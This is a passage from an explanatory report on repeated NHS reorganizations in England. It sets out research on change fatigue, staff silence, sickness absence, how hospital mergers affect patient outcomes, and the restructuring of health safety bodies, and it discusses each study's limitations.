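Hoddinott, a sharp critic of the announcement, told the committee that the process had become steadier since the start of 2026. The government had published a timetable for merging NHS England with the department, so staff at least knew when the uncertainty was supposed to end, and he thought their morale had recovered a little.

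Senior leaders in the two organizations made progress at first, but the Institute for Government reported that by September they were deadlocked over whether ministers should run the NHS's daily operations directly, and that this was delaying other decisions. NHS England staff said that Keir Starmer's government had stopped making substantive decisions about the abolition soon after announcing it.

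The boards have got further. The National Audit Office found in November that most had designed new ways of working and were well into their staff cuts, and that some newly formed boards were making progress on plans to improve health in their neighbourhoods. But officials had monitored the savings more closely than whether boards would keep the skills they needed. Earlier in the year, the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, had said it was losing confidence in the boards' ability to do their job.

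### How much time the delays add up to

Hoddinott told MPs that the boards were going through their third reorganization since 2022, counting their creation, and that no organization could build up much capability under such constant change. Shorter intervals between reorganizations leave less time for undisrupted work. If each reorganization disrupts work for *d* months and a new one comes every *T* months, the share of time disrupted is *d*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. Work is disrupted all the time if each reorganization begins before the disruption from the last one is over.

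The table uses the two delays from the London study, 18 months and, for the worst cases, 30 months. Its intervals are approximate and come from NHS history.

| Interval between reorganizations | Example | Share disrupted if *d* = 18 | Share disrupted if *d* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | Integrated care boards, July 2022 to March 2025 | 100% | 100% |
| 24 months | Walshe's average for the whole NHS | 75% | 100% |
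| 48 months | Primary care trusts, created in 2002 and merged in 2006 | 38% | 63% |
| 84 months | Primary care trusts, merged in 2006 and abolished in 2013 | 21% | 36% |

The calculation assumes that every reorganization affects the same organization, causes the same delay and comes at a regular interval. It also applies a delay that people reported in four merged trusts to any NHS body, which is a big assumption for a planning board that doesn't run wards. "Disrupted" here means that service improvements stall while routine work continues.

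The 75% figure is too high for a typical hospital because Walshe's average covers changes to every part of the NHS, and few organizations go through all of them. A minor restructuring should also delay work less than a full merger. But the formula assumes full recovery after *d* months, so any repetitive change injury would make the true loss larger than *d*/*T*.

The boards may soon face another change. In July 2026 the government promised to match their boundaries to those of regional authorities by the end of the current Parliament, which must end by the summer of 2029. HSJ reported that NHS England had told clustered boards to merge by April 2027, even where this would cut across the future boundaries. A board that merged then and had to redraw its borders in mid-2029 would have about 27 months between the two changes. If the merger delayed its other work by 18 months, it would spend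 two thirds of that time catching up.

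## How repeated change tires staff and keeps them silent

An organization can catch up on delayed work only if its staff still have the energy and will to do it, and the calculation of lost time assumed they do. People who have been through many reorganizations tend to be wearier of the next one. Weary or frightened staff also seem to speak up less, which matters more for safety than a late project does.

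### What change fatigue is

Most of the research on change fatigue uses a questionnaire that the management researchers Bernerth, Walker and Harris published in 2011. They developed it with help from change consultants and the staff of a manufacturer that had made several organizational changes in three years. People rate its six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so total scores run from 6 to 42. *The Mediating Role of Organizational Silence* (You, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nurses with a Chinese version. One statement in that version is that the organization has introduced too many change measures.

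The scale measures how people feel about the amount of change, so two colleagues in the same office can get very different scores. It also doesn't distinguish between the kinds of change that made them tired, so a merger and a new computer system count equally.

Change fatigue differs from resistance to a particular change because it comes from reforms that are already over. A nurse who opposes a ward merger because she would lose the shifts she prefers could be won over if her manager protected those shifts. A nurse with change fatigue may think the merger is sensible and still dread it. De Vries and de Vries (2021) point out in *Repetitive reorganizations, uncertainty and change fatigue* that in most theories of resistance, staff object to the coming reform because they dislike its goals, fear for their jobs or expect its drawbacks to outweigh its benefits.

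De Vries and de Vries still class fatigue as a form of resistance. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2024) separate fatigue from resistance more sharply in *A Concept Analysis of Change Fatigue Among Nurses*. They reviewed 29 publications and found four defining features of fatigue in nurses: constant exposure to change, exhaustion, a reduced sense of control and passive acceptance. They describe this acceptance as silent dissent, because the nurses are unhappy but do as they are told. According to You et al., tired nurses may even go on supporting a change, so their managers easily overlook the problem.

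Open resistance to a new structure is a nuisance to managers, but they can learn about real dangers from some of the objections. They don't get these warnings from tired employees who comply without comment.

### A survey at a much-reorganized bank

De Vries and de Vries tested whether the number of reorganizations matters at a European bank that had gone through a great many. The bank merged with another shortly before the financial crisis, and the government then nationalized it and forced it to split in two. Some divisions were reorganized more than once in a single year. The bank also created several oversight divisions and soon scrapped or recombined them.

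In 2018, team leaders asked staff in a branch of about 3,000 people to complete a questionnaire, and 340 did. The main analysis used the 190 who had answered all the relevant questions. Respondents had experienced an average of seven reorganizations during their careers. Their fatigue score averaged 4.98 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.16.

The link between the number of reorganizations and fatigue had a standardized coefficient, β, of 0.35. This means that people who had been through one standard deviation more reorganizations than their colleagues scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on fatigue, if their reorganizations had changed their work equally deeply. In points on the seven-point scale, the difference is

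0.35 × 1.16 ≈ 0.41.

An average respondent's score would therefore rise modestly, from 4.98 to about 5.4. The effect of a single reorganization depends on how much respondents varied in the number they had been through. If one standard deviation were four reorganizations, for example, each would add about a tenth of a point.

The number and intensity of reorganizations together explained 19% of the variation in fatigue. When de Vries and de Vries added workload and uncertainty about the future, the model explained about 40%. Uncertainty (β = 0.44) predicted fatigue far more strongly than workload (β = 0.12). The coefficient for the number of reorganizations stayed roughly the same, though the paper gives its final value as 0.36 in one place and 0.30 in another.

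De Vries and de Vries had expected factors such as an inspiring boss, a say in the process or a successful previous reorganization to protect staff, but none of these weakened the link. Only good communication weakened it, and only slightly. They concluded that reorganizing does lasting harm to employees' state of mind, even when it goes well, and compared the urge to keep reorganizing to a gambling addiction.

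That conclusion is stronger than the survey can support. Only 11% of staff replied. Managers were planning another reorganization and worried that a survey on fatigue would send the wrong signal, so they had team leaders recruit the respondents. The people who agreed may have been unusually fed up, or unusually willing to please their team leader. Older employees have also had time to go through more reorganizations, and the models do not separate the effect of age. With only 190 people in the analysis, finding no benefit from good leadership is weak evidence that there is none.

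The measure has a more basic problem. De Vries and de Vries kept four of the six statements, and one of those four is that the respondent has experienced too many reorganizations. People who have experienced more are bound to agree with it more often, so part of the 0.35 comes from asking nearly the same question twice. The survey also didn't follow any reorganization to its end, so it can't establish the paper's claim that each one is less likely to succeed than the one before.

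One of the researchers also spent six months inside the bank. She found that, as a new reorganization approached, many employees cared less about doing a good job than about showing that their job was essential. Many were updating their CVs. This observation comes from only one workplace, but it suggests that reorganization could harm safety even if nobody is exhausted. Successful safety work often goes unnoticed, so people who need to look indispensable have a reason to spend their time on something else.

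### Sickness absence and the time recovery takes

Absence records provide evidence that doesn't depend on how staff answer a questionnaire. *Repetitive reform*, by Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues, summarizes a study that three of them published in 2019 on 34 public organizations in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The three compared the organizations' histories of mergers, splits and other structural reforms with their absence rates between 2012 and 2016. Absence rose significantly in organizations that went through successive, far-reaching reforms, and the rise seemed to be greater when the reforms came close together.

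Wynen and colleagues interpret this as repetitive change injury, with the anxiety from each new reform adding to what remains from the last.

The Flemish study is the most direct evidence in this section that repetition itself does damage, because it could have found the opposite. People often get better at things they do repeatedly, and staff who had been through three reorganizations might have coped well with a fourth. But the study covered only 34 organizations, and governments may be more likely to reform an organization whose staff are already unhappy. The rise, though statistically significant, may also be small.

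A Norwegian study gives a better idea of the size and timing of the harm, though it looks at mergers one at a time. *The effect of hospital mergers on long-term sickness absence among hospital employees* (Kjekshus, Bernstrøm and colleagues, 2014) used national records on 107,209 employees at hospitals across Norway, where 23 mergers involved 57 hospitals between 2000 and 2009. Long-term absence meant more than 16 consecutive days off sick, which required a doctor's certificate.

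They compared each employee's risk in the years around a merger with the same employee's risk in other years. This kept lasting differences between people, such as a chronic illness or a lower threshold for calling in sick, from distorting the result. They also adjusted for the general rise in absence and for a 2004 change in the sick-pay rules. The table gives the odds of a long-term absence relative to years without a merger. Year 0 is the last year in which the hospitals reported their figures separately, and an asterisk marks results that chance is unlikely to explain.

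| Year | All staff | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05* | 1.04* | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.04* | 1.05* | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.07* | 1.08* | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.09* | 1.08* | 1.17* |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

For a woman with an average risk, the increase in year 4 raised the chance of a long-term absence from 28.2% to 29.8%. That is about 16 more women off sick long-term for every 1,000 employed. Women with such absences missed more than three months of work in the year on average. The pattern for men is less clear, partly because they made up only about a fifth of the staff.

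These mergers did not involve layoffs, and most of the merged hospitals gained staff, so fear of redundancy is unlikely to explain the rises in absence. Kjekshus and colleagues suggest that news of the merger caused the first rise and that later internal changes, such as moving services and adding a layer of management, caused the second. They had no records of what happened inside each hospital, so this is a guess, but it fits the London trusts, where departments were still not fully joined two years after the merger.

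However, Kjekshus and colleagues cite a Swedish study of 24,036 employees that found no effect of mergers on absences of 90 days or more, and a Danish study that found no change in depression when local governments merged. The Swedish researchers measured absence up to nine years after a merger, when any effect may have faded. The Danish researchers took their baseline measurements in the nine months before the merger, when staff may already have been worried about it.

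If the Norwegian pattern is right, the effect on health was greatest in year 4, long after managers would normally consider a merger finished. The apparent recovery in year 5 is uncertain, because the estimate is the same as in year 2 and only the margin of error differs. The government restructured both the primary care trusts and the integrated care boards again in less time than the Norwegian hospitals seem to have needed to recover. The comparison is rough, because planning staff don't work night shifts or lift patients, but it gives some reason to think that NHS reorganizations often come before staff have recovered from the last one.

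### Why people under threat say less

Staff keep quiet out of fear as well as tiredness. In 1981 Staw, Sandelands and Dutton described "threat rigidity", the tendency of organizations under threat to centralize decisions and share less information. Executives try to regain control by making decisions themselves and adding rules. Frontline staff have less discretion and take fewer risks. Everyone relies more on familiar routines, even though a new structure may have made them outdated.

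A reorganization can set off threat rigidity because it threatens people's jobs, status and budgets. The people who first notice a safety problem usually work far from the top. Threat rigidity moves decisions even further from them, so a warning has to pass through more people, each with more reason to avoid trouble. Wynen and colleagues think the reaction normally subsides once staff are used to the new arrangements, but that rapid reforms can keep it going.

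Some of the same researchers studied one of its likely results, defensive silence, which means withholding concerns or ideas out of fear of the consequences. In *Just keep silent…Defensive silence as a reaction to successive structural reforms*, Wynen, Kleizen and colleagues (2020) combined Norwegian staff surveys with a database of structural reforms, and found that repeated reforms affected how much employees kept quiet out of fear. The database is an important strength because it recorded the reforms separately from the surveys. At the bank, the same people reported both their fatigue and their history of reorganizations, so a gloomy mood could have influenced both answers.

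The surveys still relied on staff to report their own silence, and staff who are afraid to speak up may be afraid to say so in a survey. The surveys also asked about ideas and opinions at work in general, and someone who won't criticize a new filing system might still report a dangerous doctor.

The University of Antwerp, where most of this work takes place, lists other studies in the series that link repeated reform to less support for innovation and more attention to political signals. One connects workplace change in the Australian civil service with bullying and harassment. The findings are consistent with one another, but nearly all of them come from the same small group of researchers, who acknowledge that little is known about why the effects occur.

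Defensive silence would make the loss of corporate memory worse. Relying on staff to volunteer bad news during a merger is risky, because many of them are competing for fewer posts and their new bosses may not want to hear that they have inherited a problem. The new West Midlands authority relied on this in 2006, and nobody mentioned Stafford, though fear was probably not the reason.

### Tired nurses, silence and bedsores

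Two studies of Chinese nurses published in 2026 connect change fatigue more directly to patient care. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2026), in *Perceived Organizational Support and Nurses’ Pressure Injury Care Behaviors*, surveyed 524 nurses at three hospitals in Xinjiang about preventing pressure injuries, or bedsores. Prevention involves routine tasks that a tired nurse could easily skip, such as checking skin and turning patients regularly. Nurses with more change fatigue reported doing these tasks less well (β = −0.187, after adjustment for how supported and confident they felt).

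The care scores, on a scale from 14 to 70, had a standard deviation of 9.66 points, so a nurse with one standard deviation more fatigue would score about 1.8 points lower. Support and confidence were much more strongly linked to care than fatigue was. When Zhang and colleagues also adjusted for the nurses' experience and hospital, the β for fatigue shrank to −0.163, or about 1.6 points.

Nurses at one of the three hospitals had the highest fatigue, the least support and confidence, and the poorest care scores. Something else about that hospital, such as poor management or too few nurses, could have caused all of these results, and three hospitals are too few to rule this out. Zhang and colleagues call change fatigue a possible "upstream risk factor" for preventable injuries, but they did not count any injuries.

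You et al. surveyed 1,067 nurses at five hospitals in Ningxia and found a correlation of 0.440 between change fatigue and silence at work, so the two shared about 19% of their variation (0.440 squared). Fatigue correlated about equally with defensive silence (0.395), silence because nurses thought nobody would listen (0.425), and silence because they did not care (0.397).

A manager's promise not to punish people who speak up might reassure a frightened nurse, but it gives a nurse who thinks speaking up is futile no reason to change her mind. She would need to see that someone had acted on an earlier concern.

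Both studies surveyed staff only once, so they can't show whether fatigue caused the silence or the poorer care. Bad management on a ward could make nurses tired of change, reluctant to speak up and too short of time to turn patients. All the answers were self-reported. Managers also helped send the invitations to the nurses in Ningxia, which may have made nurses who were afraid to speak up less likely to say so.

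The studies offer even less evidence about reorganization in particular. Only 26% of the Ningxia nurses said they faced continuous or frequent change. Of these, 86% mentioned upgrades to information systems and 76% new techniques or equipment, while 67% mentioned moves to different jobs. Yet the average fatigue score across all the nurses was slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so some of them may have been reporting general tiredness rather than fatigue from change.

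Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 nurses in Guangdong for *Nurses’ experiences of change fatigue during healthcare reforms*. One nurse said that new changes arrived before staff had adapted to the last, as if they were chasing a goal they could never reach. Another described colleagues passing routine work to one another to avoid doing it. A third wanted a settled period after each major change. The changes these nurses faced included new payment systems and equipment as well as merged nursing units, so a health system could presumably cause the same fatigue without changing its structure.

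### Morale in the NHS since March 2025

Staff surveys from the current English reorganization cover people whose organizations are definitely being abolished, merged or cut, but they provide little evidence about repeated change.

Morale fell at all 19 of the integrated care boards that responded to the 2025 NHS staff survey, according to Hoddinott. HSJ's *ICB morale plummets amid restructures* called the drop huge and reported that nearly half the boards had opted out. The survey is compulsory only for hospital and other NHS trusts, according to Picker, which coordinates it. Some boards may have opted out because they expected bad results or were too busy reorganizing, so the true picture could be worse. Results across the wider NHS barely changed that year, according to NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026), so a general slump in the health service can't explain the fall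 at the boards.

The health department's score for staff engagement, which covers things like pride in the organization and motivation, fell six points to 57% in the *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026). This was the largest drop among the 19 main government organizations. But the *Civil Service People Survey 2024* (2025) had recorded a five-point rise, one of the largest that year, so the 2025 fall only took engagement roughly back to its 2023 level.

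The department's score for leadership and managing change, which is harder to explain away, fell by 13 points to 40% in 2025, after rising by six the year before. The fall was about twice as large as the earlier rise, though the two are not exactly comparable because the civil service removed some of the questions behind the score in 2025.

The fullest results come from NHS England itself. NHS England (2026) received replies from 9,900 of its staff, or 66%, in autumn 2025, about six months after ministers announced its abolition. Morale fell from 5.73 to 5.35 out of 10. This score is the average of three others:

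| Part of the morale score | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about leaving (higher means fewer thoughts of leaving) | 5.43 | 4.56 | −0.87 |
| Work pressure (higher means less pressure) | 5.36 | 5.26 | −0.10 |
| Sources of stress (higher means less stress) | 6.39 | 6.22 | −0.17 |

Thoughts of leaving account for about three quarters of the fall, while work pressure hardly changed. The bank survey also found that uncertainty mattered much more than workload. However, NHS England's staff knew that ministers wanted to halve the combined workforce of their organization and the department. Many would have thought about leaving even if this had been the first reorganization of their careers, so their survey is better evidence of the effect of threatened job losses than of change fatigue.

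The results on speaking up are more worrying for safety, because NHS England is an oversight body whose staff, like the people who test models for dangers at AI labs, are there partly to raise concerns. The share who said they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them in the organization fell from 53% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. The share confident that the organization would address their concern fell from 36% to 27%.

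The share of staff who would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice fell less, from 55% to 52%. People may hesitate to criticize the reorganization, or the managers deciding on their jobs, and still be willing to report a dangerous ward. But many of the failures described earlier were organizational, such as a duty with no owner or a monitoring system that nobody was running, and staff would not naturally have described them as unsafe clinical practice.

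Staff also continued to trust their immediate managers, whose ratings held steady or rose slightly, and 79% said that their manager cared about their concerns. But no more than 18% thought that change was being managed well, either across NHS England or in their own part of it, and only 12% thought that NHS England had a clear vision for the future. Most people could therefore still take a worry to their own manager, even if they doubted that anyone higher up would act on it. Breaking up teams during the merger is risky because many staff would lose the one manager they still trusted with bad news.

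## Whether patients come to harm

Lost knowledge, stalled projects and staff who don't speak up should all make care more dangerous, but they might not harm patients. Nurses may treat patients just as well while the managers above them change jobs. Inquiries can't settle whether reorganization harms patients because they only investigate places where something went wrong. Researchers have therefore compared death rates, readmissions and waiting times at hospitals that reorganized with those at hospitals that did not. Most have studied mergers, which affect only some hospitals and happen on a known date.

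### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose a government merges some of its hospitals, and researchers record the death rate among emergency patients before and after. The figures are invented.

| Hospitals | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 12.0% | 11.5% | −0.5 |
| Not merged | 10.0% | 9.0% | −1.0 |

Someone who saw only the "after" column might conclude that merging adds 2.5 deaths per 100 patients. But governments often merge hospitals that are already struggling, and these had more deaths to begin with. Someone who saw only the top row might conclude that merging saves lives, when in fact treatment was improving everywhere and the other hospitals improved twice as fast. It is fairer to compare the two changes, a method called difference-in-differences:

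−0.5 − (−1.0) = +0.5.

On this estimate, the mergers led to one extra death per 200 patients. The estimate assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the mergers. If the government chose hospitals whose care was getting worse, they would have fallen further behind anyway. If it chose them after one unusually bad year, they would probably have recovered anyway, and that recovery could hide harm from the mergers.

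A national reform leaves no comparison group, so the bottom row of the table would be missing. Researchers would see the death rate fall from 12.0% to 11.5% but could not tell that it would have fallen to 11.0% without the reform.

The other obstacle is chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two death rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is about

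*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Detecting a rise in harm from 11.0% to 11.5% of patients takes about 63,000 patients per group. If the harm affects only one patient in 1,000, detecting the same proportional rise takes about 7.8 million per group. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* (Lopez Bernal, Lu and colleagues, 2017) puts a typical year's admissions to English NHS hospitals at 14.9 million, fewer than the two groups combined. Deaths of mothers in childbirth, like the three at Morecambe Bay, are rarer still, so a reorganization could make them more common without any statistical study detecting the increase.

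### England's hospital mergers

*Can governments do it better?* (Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper, 2012) addresses the first of these problems, how hospitals were chosen for merger. England had about 223 short-term general hospitals in 1997, counting each trust as one hospital, and 112 of them had merged by 2006. The number of hospitals in the median local market fell from seven to five.

The three economists compared each merging hospital with the three most similar hospitals that never merged, matching them on beds, finances, teaching or specialist status, and wages and death rates in the surrounding area. They left out hospitals in the same local market because the merger might have affected those too. Without the merger, the merging hospital would presumably have followed the same trend as its matches. The economists tracked results from two years before officials approved each merger to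 four years after, combining the partners' figures for the years when they were still separate.

Matching can't adjust for differences that researchers don't observe, such as a weak chief executive. Gaynor and colleagues argue that this matters less here because politics often decided which of two similar hospitals merged. Hospital closures are unpopular in Britain, and an MP with a small majority has more to gain from fighting a closure than an MP in a safe seat. *Can Governments Do It Better?* (2011), an earlier version of the paper, reports about 10% more hospitals per person in constituencies that Labour had won by less than five percentage points.

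On average, 8% of constituencies around hospitals that merged were marginal, compared with 16% around hospitals that never merged. Most of that gap remained after matching. Marginal seats did not get extra NHS money, which each area received under a formula based on population and need. Electoral politics therefore affected whether a hospital merged but should have had no direct effect on its later performance, which makes the choice of which hospitals merged close to random.

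This is a good argument, but it doesn't make the mergers fully random. Hospitals near marginal seats also had more rivals nearby, and Gaynor and colleagues cite research showing that competition improves hospital management. The unmerged hospitals could have been improving faster because of that competition.

The table shows how merged hospitals had changed four years after approval, compared with the trend at the matched hospitals. The last column gives an approximate 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data), based on the study's published standard errors.

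| Measure | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | −11% | −15% to −6% |
| Staff | −11% | −17% to −5% |
| Admissions per member of staff | +4% | −3% to +12% |
| Annual surplus | −£2.9 million | −£5.3 million to −£0.5 million |
| Average wait for planned admission | +10% | +2% to +19% |
| Patients waiting 180 days or more | +3.2 points | +0.7 to +5.8 points |
| Heart attack death rate | 0% | −12% to +13% |
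| Stroke death rate | +6% | −2% to +14% |
| Hip fracture death rate | −7% | −15% to +1% |
| Stroke readmissions | +10% | −3% to +25% |

The merged hospitals shrank without becoming more productive. They spent a larger share of their budgets on agency staff, which helps explain why total spending fell much less than staff numbers. They also lost an extra £2.9 million a year, a large amount for hospitals whose average deficit was just under £1 million.

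Patients waited roughly nine days longer for planned treatment, on a typical wait of 90 days. This was probably due more to the loss of about 11% of beds than to confusion or tired staff. Longer waits are bad for people in pain, but the study did not measure whether anyone's condition got worse while they waited.

The stroke figures come closest to showing physical harm. Two years after the mergers were approved, the death rate among stroke patients was about 7% above trend. The rate before the mergers was about 28%, so this would mean about two more deaths for every 100 stroke patients. Gaynor and colleagues found no sign that the merged hospitals were attracting sicker patients.

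However, they tested seven clinical measures in each of six years, so some of the 42 results could look alarming by chance. When they tested all six years together, the *F*-statistics for stroke deaths and readmissions were 1.68 and 1.64, below the roughly 2.3 needed for significance. Stroke readmissions had also begun to rise before the hospitals merged. Preparing for the merger may have distracted managers, or stroke care at these hospitals may already have been getting worse.

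Gaynor and colleagues conclude that the mergers achieved little beyond reducing hospital activity. Propper adds in *NHS hospital mergers*, a summary for general readers, that merging is unlikely to be the best way to deal with poorly performing hospitals. Finding few benefits does not prove that the mergers harmed patients. But "no significant change" does not rule out harm either, because with only about 43 merged hospitals in the analysis, the results are compatible with either a rise or a fall of an eighth in heart attack deaths.

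### Hospital acquisitions in the United States

*Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) has a much larger sample. It compares 246 American hospitals that another hospital or chain acquired between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that kept the same owner. Its figures on deaths and readmissions cover patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

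Three years after the acquisition, the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission had changed by −0.03 percentage points (confidence interval −0.20 to +0.14) relative to the comparison hospitals, where the average was about 6.5%. Readmissions did not change significantly either. These results are much better evidence against a large effect than those of the English study.

Still, a small effect per patient can add up to many deaths. The acquired hospitals each admitted about 3,000 Medicare patients a year, so the upper end of the interval, 0.14 percentage points, would mean about four extra deaths per hospital per year, or roughly 1,000 across all 246. The lower end would mean six fewer deaths per hospital per year. Both ends are unlikely, but a finding of "no significant change" is consistent with any value between them.

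Patients did rate their care worse. An average hospital fell from the 50th percentile to about the 41st on a combined patient-survey score. Beaulieu and colleagues doubt that disruption from the merger caused this, because they would expect disruption to pass, but ratings kept falling for four years. The decline was concentrated among hospitals whose new owners already had low ratings, which suggests that some owners introduced poor practices.

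The acquired hospitals also got better at giving recommended treatments, but nearly all of that improvement came before the acquisition. Anyone who simply compared performance before and after would have credited the improvement to the new owners.

American hospital acquisitions are a weaker test of the hazard than NHS mergers, because hospitals or their owners choose them and because an acquisition can change a hospital's owner without combining its departments with another hospital's.

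Other American results are more favourable. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) compared 172 merged rural hospitals with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths from heart attacks, heart failure, strokes and pneumonia fell more at the merged hospitals. A small rural hospital may gain specialists or money from a larger partner, while a city hospital merging with its neighbour might not.

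Wang, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Quality and Safety Outcomes of a Hospital Merger Following a Full Integration*, studied 181,252 patients at a New York hospital serving many poor patients. Death rates fell over three years as the new owner fully combined the hospital's clinical and management systems with its own, which involved more reorganization than a change of ownership alone. But the study covers only one hospital, which may have had unusual room to improve.

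*Impact of hospital mergers* (Mariani, Sisti and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 studies published up to January 2020 and found the evidence insufficient on every measure. It did find that deaths and readmissions after heart attacks and strokes tended to rise. However, only five of the studies measured clinical outcomes such as deaths, and two of those were the English and American studies of multiple mergers described above.

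### Reorganizing a whole country

When England replaced its primary care trusts with GP-led groups in 2013, every area changed at once, so Lopez Bernal and colleagues used Scotland, which did not make the change, as the comparison. By the end of 2015, first visits to hospital specialists in England were 12.7% higher than expected from the earlier trend, or 647,000 extra visits in three months. There was no such rise in Scotland. The reform's supporters had expected the opposite, that GPs would keep more patients out of hospital.

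More specialist visits could mean that patients were getting help sooner or that GPs were too busy to treat them. The study did not look at deaths. If something else changed only in England at about the same time, comparing England with Scotland also can't isolate the effect of the reorganization.

In 2007 Denmark began gradually concentrating emergency care in fewer hospitals, planning to go from 44 to 21 by 2025. It also required specialists to be present day and night, and patients to get a referral before coming to an emergency department. *Mortality before and after reconfiguration of the Danish hospital-based emergency healthcare system* (Flojstrup, Bogh and colleagues, 2022) analysed 11.4 million unplanned visits and admissions between 2007 and 2016. Hospitals changed at different times, and three did not change at all, which gave researchers more to compare.

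Before the reform, the risk of dying within 30 days was falling by 3.5% a year. Afterwards it kept falling, but 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly. After five years, deaths would be about 2% higher than if the old trend had continued:

1.004⁵ ≈ 1.02.

The result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). It also depends on the assumption that Danish hospitals could have kept improving at the old rate, even though the easiest improvements often come first. Deaths in hospital showed no significant change in trend.

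Some conditions improved even though the averages don't show it. Flojstrup and colleagues had expected five urgent conditions to benefit from having specialists at hand, and four did on at least one measure of deaths: heart attack, stroke, major trauma and aortic aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery). Pneumonia and hip fracture stayed the same, as expected. This overall pattern is hard to explain by chance, although the heart attack result is doubtful evidence for the reform because suspected cases had been going to four specialist hospitals since 2003.

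Results also varied between hospitals. In *Evaluating dynamic patterns in mortality before and after reconfiguration of the Danish emergency healthcare system*, Fløjstrup, Kollerup and colleagues (2024) found that deaths dropped sharply at three of 20 hospitals around the time they reorganized, with no major effect at the others.

### Stroke care in London and Manchester

The best evidence that a reorganization can save lives comes from two English cities. Before 2010, ambulances in London and Greater Manchester took stroke patients to the nearest emergency department. London then created eight hyperacute stroke units, which offer immediate brain scans and clot-dissolving drugs at any hour, and ambulances took every suspected stroke patient to one of them. Deaths fell, and Morris, Ramsay and colleagues (2019) found in *Impact and sustainability of centralising acute stroke services in English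 metropolitan areas* that the improvement had lasted until at least March 2016. Naomi Fulop, a member of the team, had earlier found that mergers of London trusts delayed improvements to services.

Greater Manchester made a more limited change in 2010. Only patients who arrived within four hours of their first symptoms went to a specialist unit, so only about 39% of stroke patients were treated in one, compared with 93% in London. The change had no measurable effect on deaths. In 2015 Greater Manchester opened the units to all stroke patients, and the share treated there rose to 86%.

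Morris and colleagues found that the 90-day death rate among patients treated in the units afterwards fell by 1.8 percentage points more than in the rest of England (confidence interval 0.2 to 3.4). They calculated that this meant 69 fewer deaths a year.

That figure may overstate the reform's benefit, because the units were admitting a different mix of patients after 2015. The researchers adjusted for age, type of stroke and other illnesses, but they could not adjust for everything. The result for all stroke patients, wherever they were treated, avoids this problem. It showed a fall of about 1.3 points, which just missed statistical significance (the interval ran from a fall of 2.7 to a rise of 0.01).

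However, Morris and colleagues cite other research that found outcomes in London got worse for the minority of stroke patients not treated in the new units.

Unlike most NHS reorganizations, these changes gave patients a treatment already known to work. Research had long shown that stroke patients do better in specialist units, and the planners redirected ambulances so that more people could reach one. The mergers of 1997 to 2006 mainly changed which board ran a hospital, in the hope that care would improve.

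Life expectancy in Greater Manchester improved relative to comparable areas in the four years after the region gained more control over its public services, according to the Health Foundation, a charity that funds health research. But results were mixed across the 98 indicators in the study, and the foundation says the reasons for the improvement remain unclear. Housing, jobs and schools also affect how long people live, so the way the NHS was organized may have had little to do with the improvement.

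### The effect of a series

None of these studies directly tests repetitive change injury. They estimate the effect of a single merger or reform, usually within three or four years, without distinguishing a hospital's first reorganization from its fourth.

Greater Manchester's stroke service, which the NHS reorganized twice in five years, is the closest example of a series of reorganizations. The second change went better than the first. It also completed what the first had started, whereas many NHS reorganizations have undone earlier ones. This suggests that repeated reorganization need not be harmful when each change builds on the last, but two changes to one service are limited evidence.

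The English merger study is persuasive because it compares merged hospitals with unmerged ones, but that comparison can't show the effect of repeated national reform. The government reorganized the bodies above England's hospitals in 1999 and again in 2002, whether or not the hospitals themselves were merging. If those reorganizations caused deaths, they did so at merged and unmerged hospitals alike, so the deaths would not appear as a difference between the two groups.

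A better test would count how many reorganizations each hospital went through over a decade or more, including those of the bodies supervising it, and relate the total to deaths and injuries. The Flemish study that linked repeated reform to sick leave used organizations' histories in this way. The selection problem would remain with hospitals, since those reorganized most often are probably also the ones that governments were most worried about.

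## What happens when the safety bodies themselves are reorganized

Any harm to patients from reorganizing an inspectorate comes later, when care at a hospital deteriorates and the inspectors take longer to notice. The reorganization does not immediately change how nurses treat patients.

Safety bodies, like other organizations, lose time and knowledge when they are reorganized. Inspectors hand over unfinished cases, often to people who have never visited the hospital concerned, and specialists leave or become generalists. A merger can also put a safety body inside an organization it is supposed to examine, so that it loses its independence. New staff can relearn a case and clear a backlog, but the body won't regain its independence until it is reorganized again.

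### England's changing safety bodies

| Task | Body | Years | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting care | Commission for Health Improvement | 2000–2004 | The Healthcare Commission replaced it |
| Inspecting care | Healthcare Commission | 2004–2009 | Merged with two other inspectorates to form the Care Quality Commission |
| Inspecting care | Care Quality Commission | 2009– | Still the inspectorate and regulator |
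| Collecting reports of safety incidents | National Patient Safety Agency | 2001–2012 | Abolished; this work went to what became NHS England |
| Investigating safety risks | Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch | 2017–2023 | An independent statutory body replaced it |
| Investigating safety risks | Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) | 2023– | Ministers planned to merge it into the Care Quality Commission, then changed their minds |

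Ministers announced in 2002 that they would replace the two-year-old Commission for Health Improvement. Its successor, the Healthcare Commission, was less than a year old when ministers announced its merger in 2005, so it did most of its work knowing that it would close. It still investigated the outbreaks at Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells, and it exposed the failures at Stafford in a report it published two weeks before it closed. The threat of abolition evidently doesn't stop a safety body from doing good work, at least while its specialist teams stay together.

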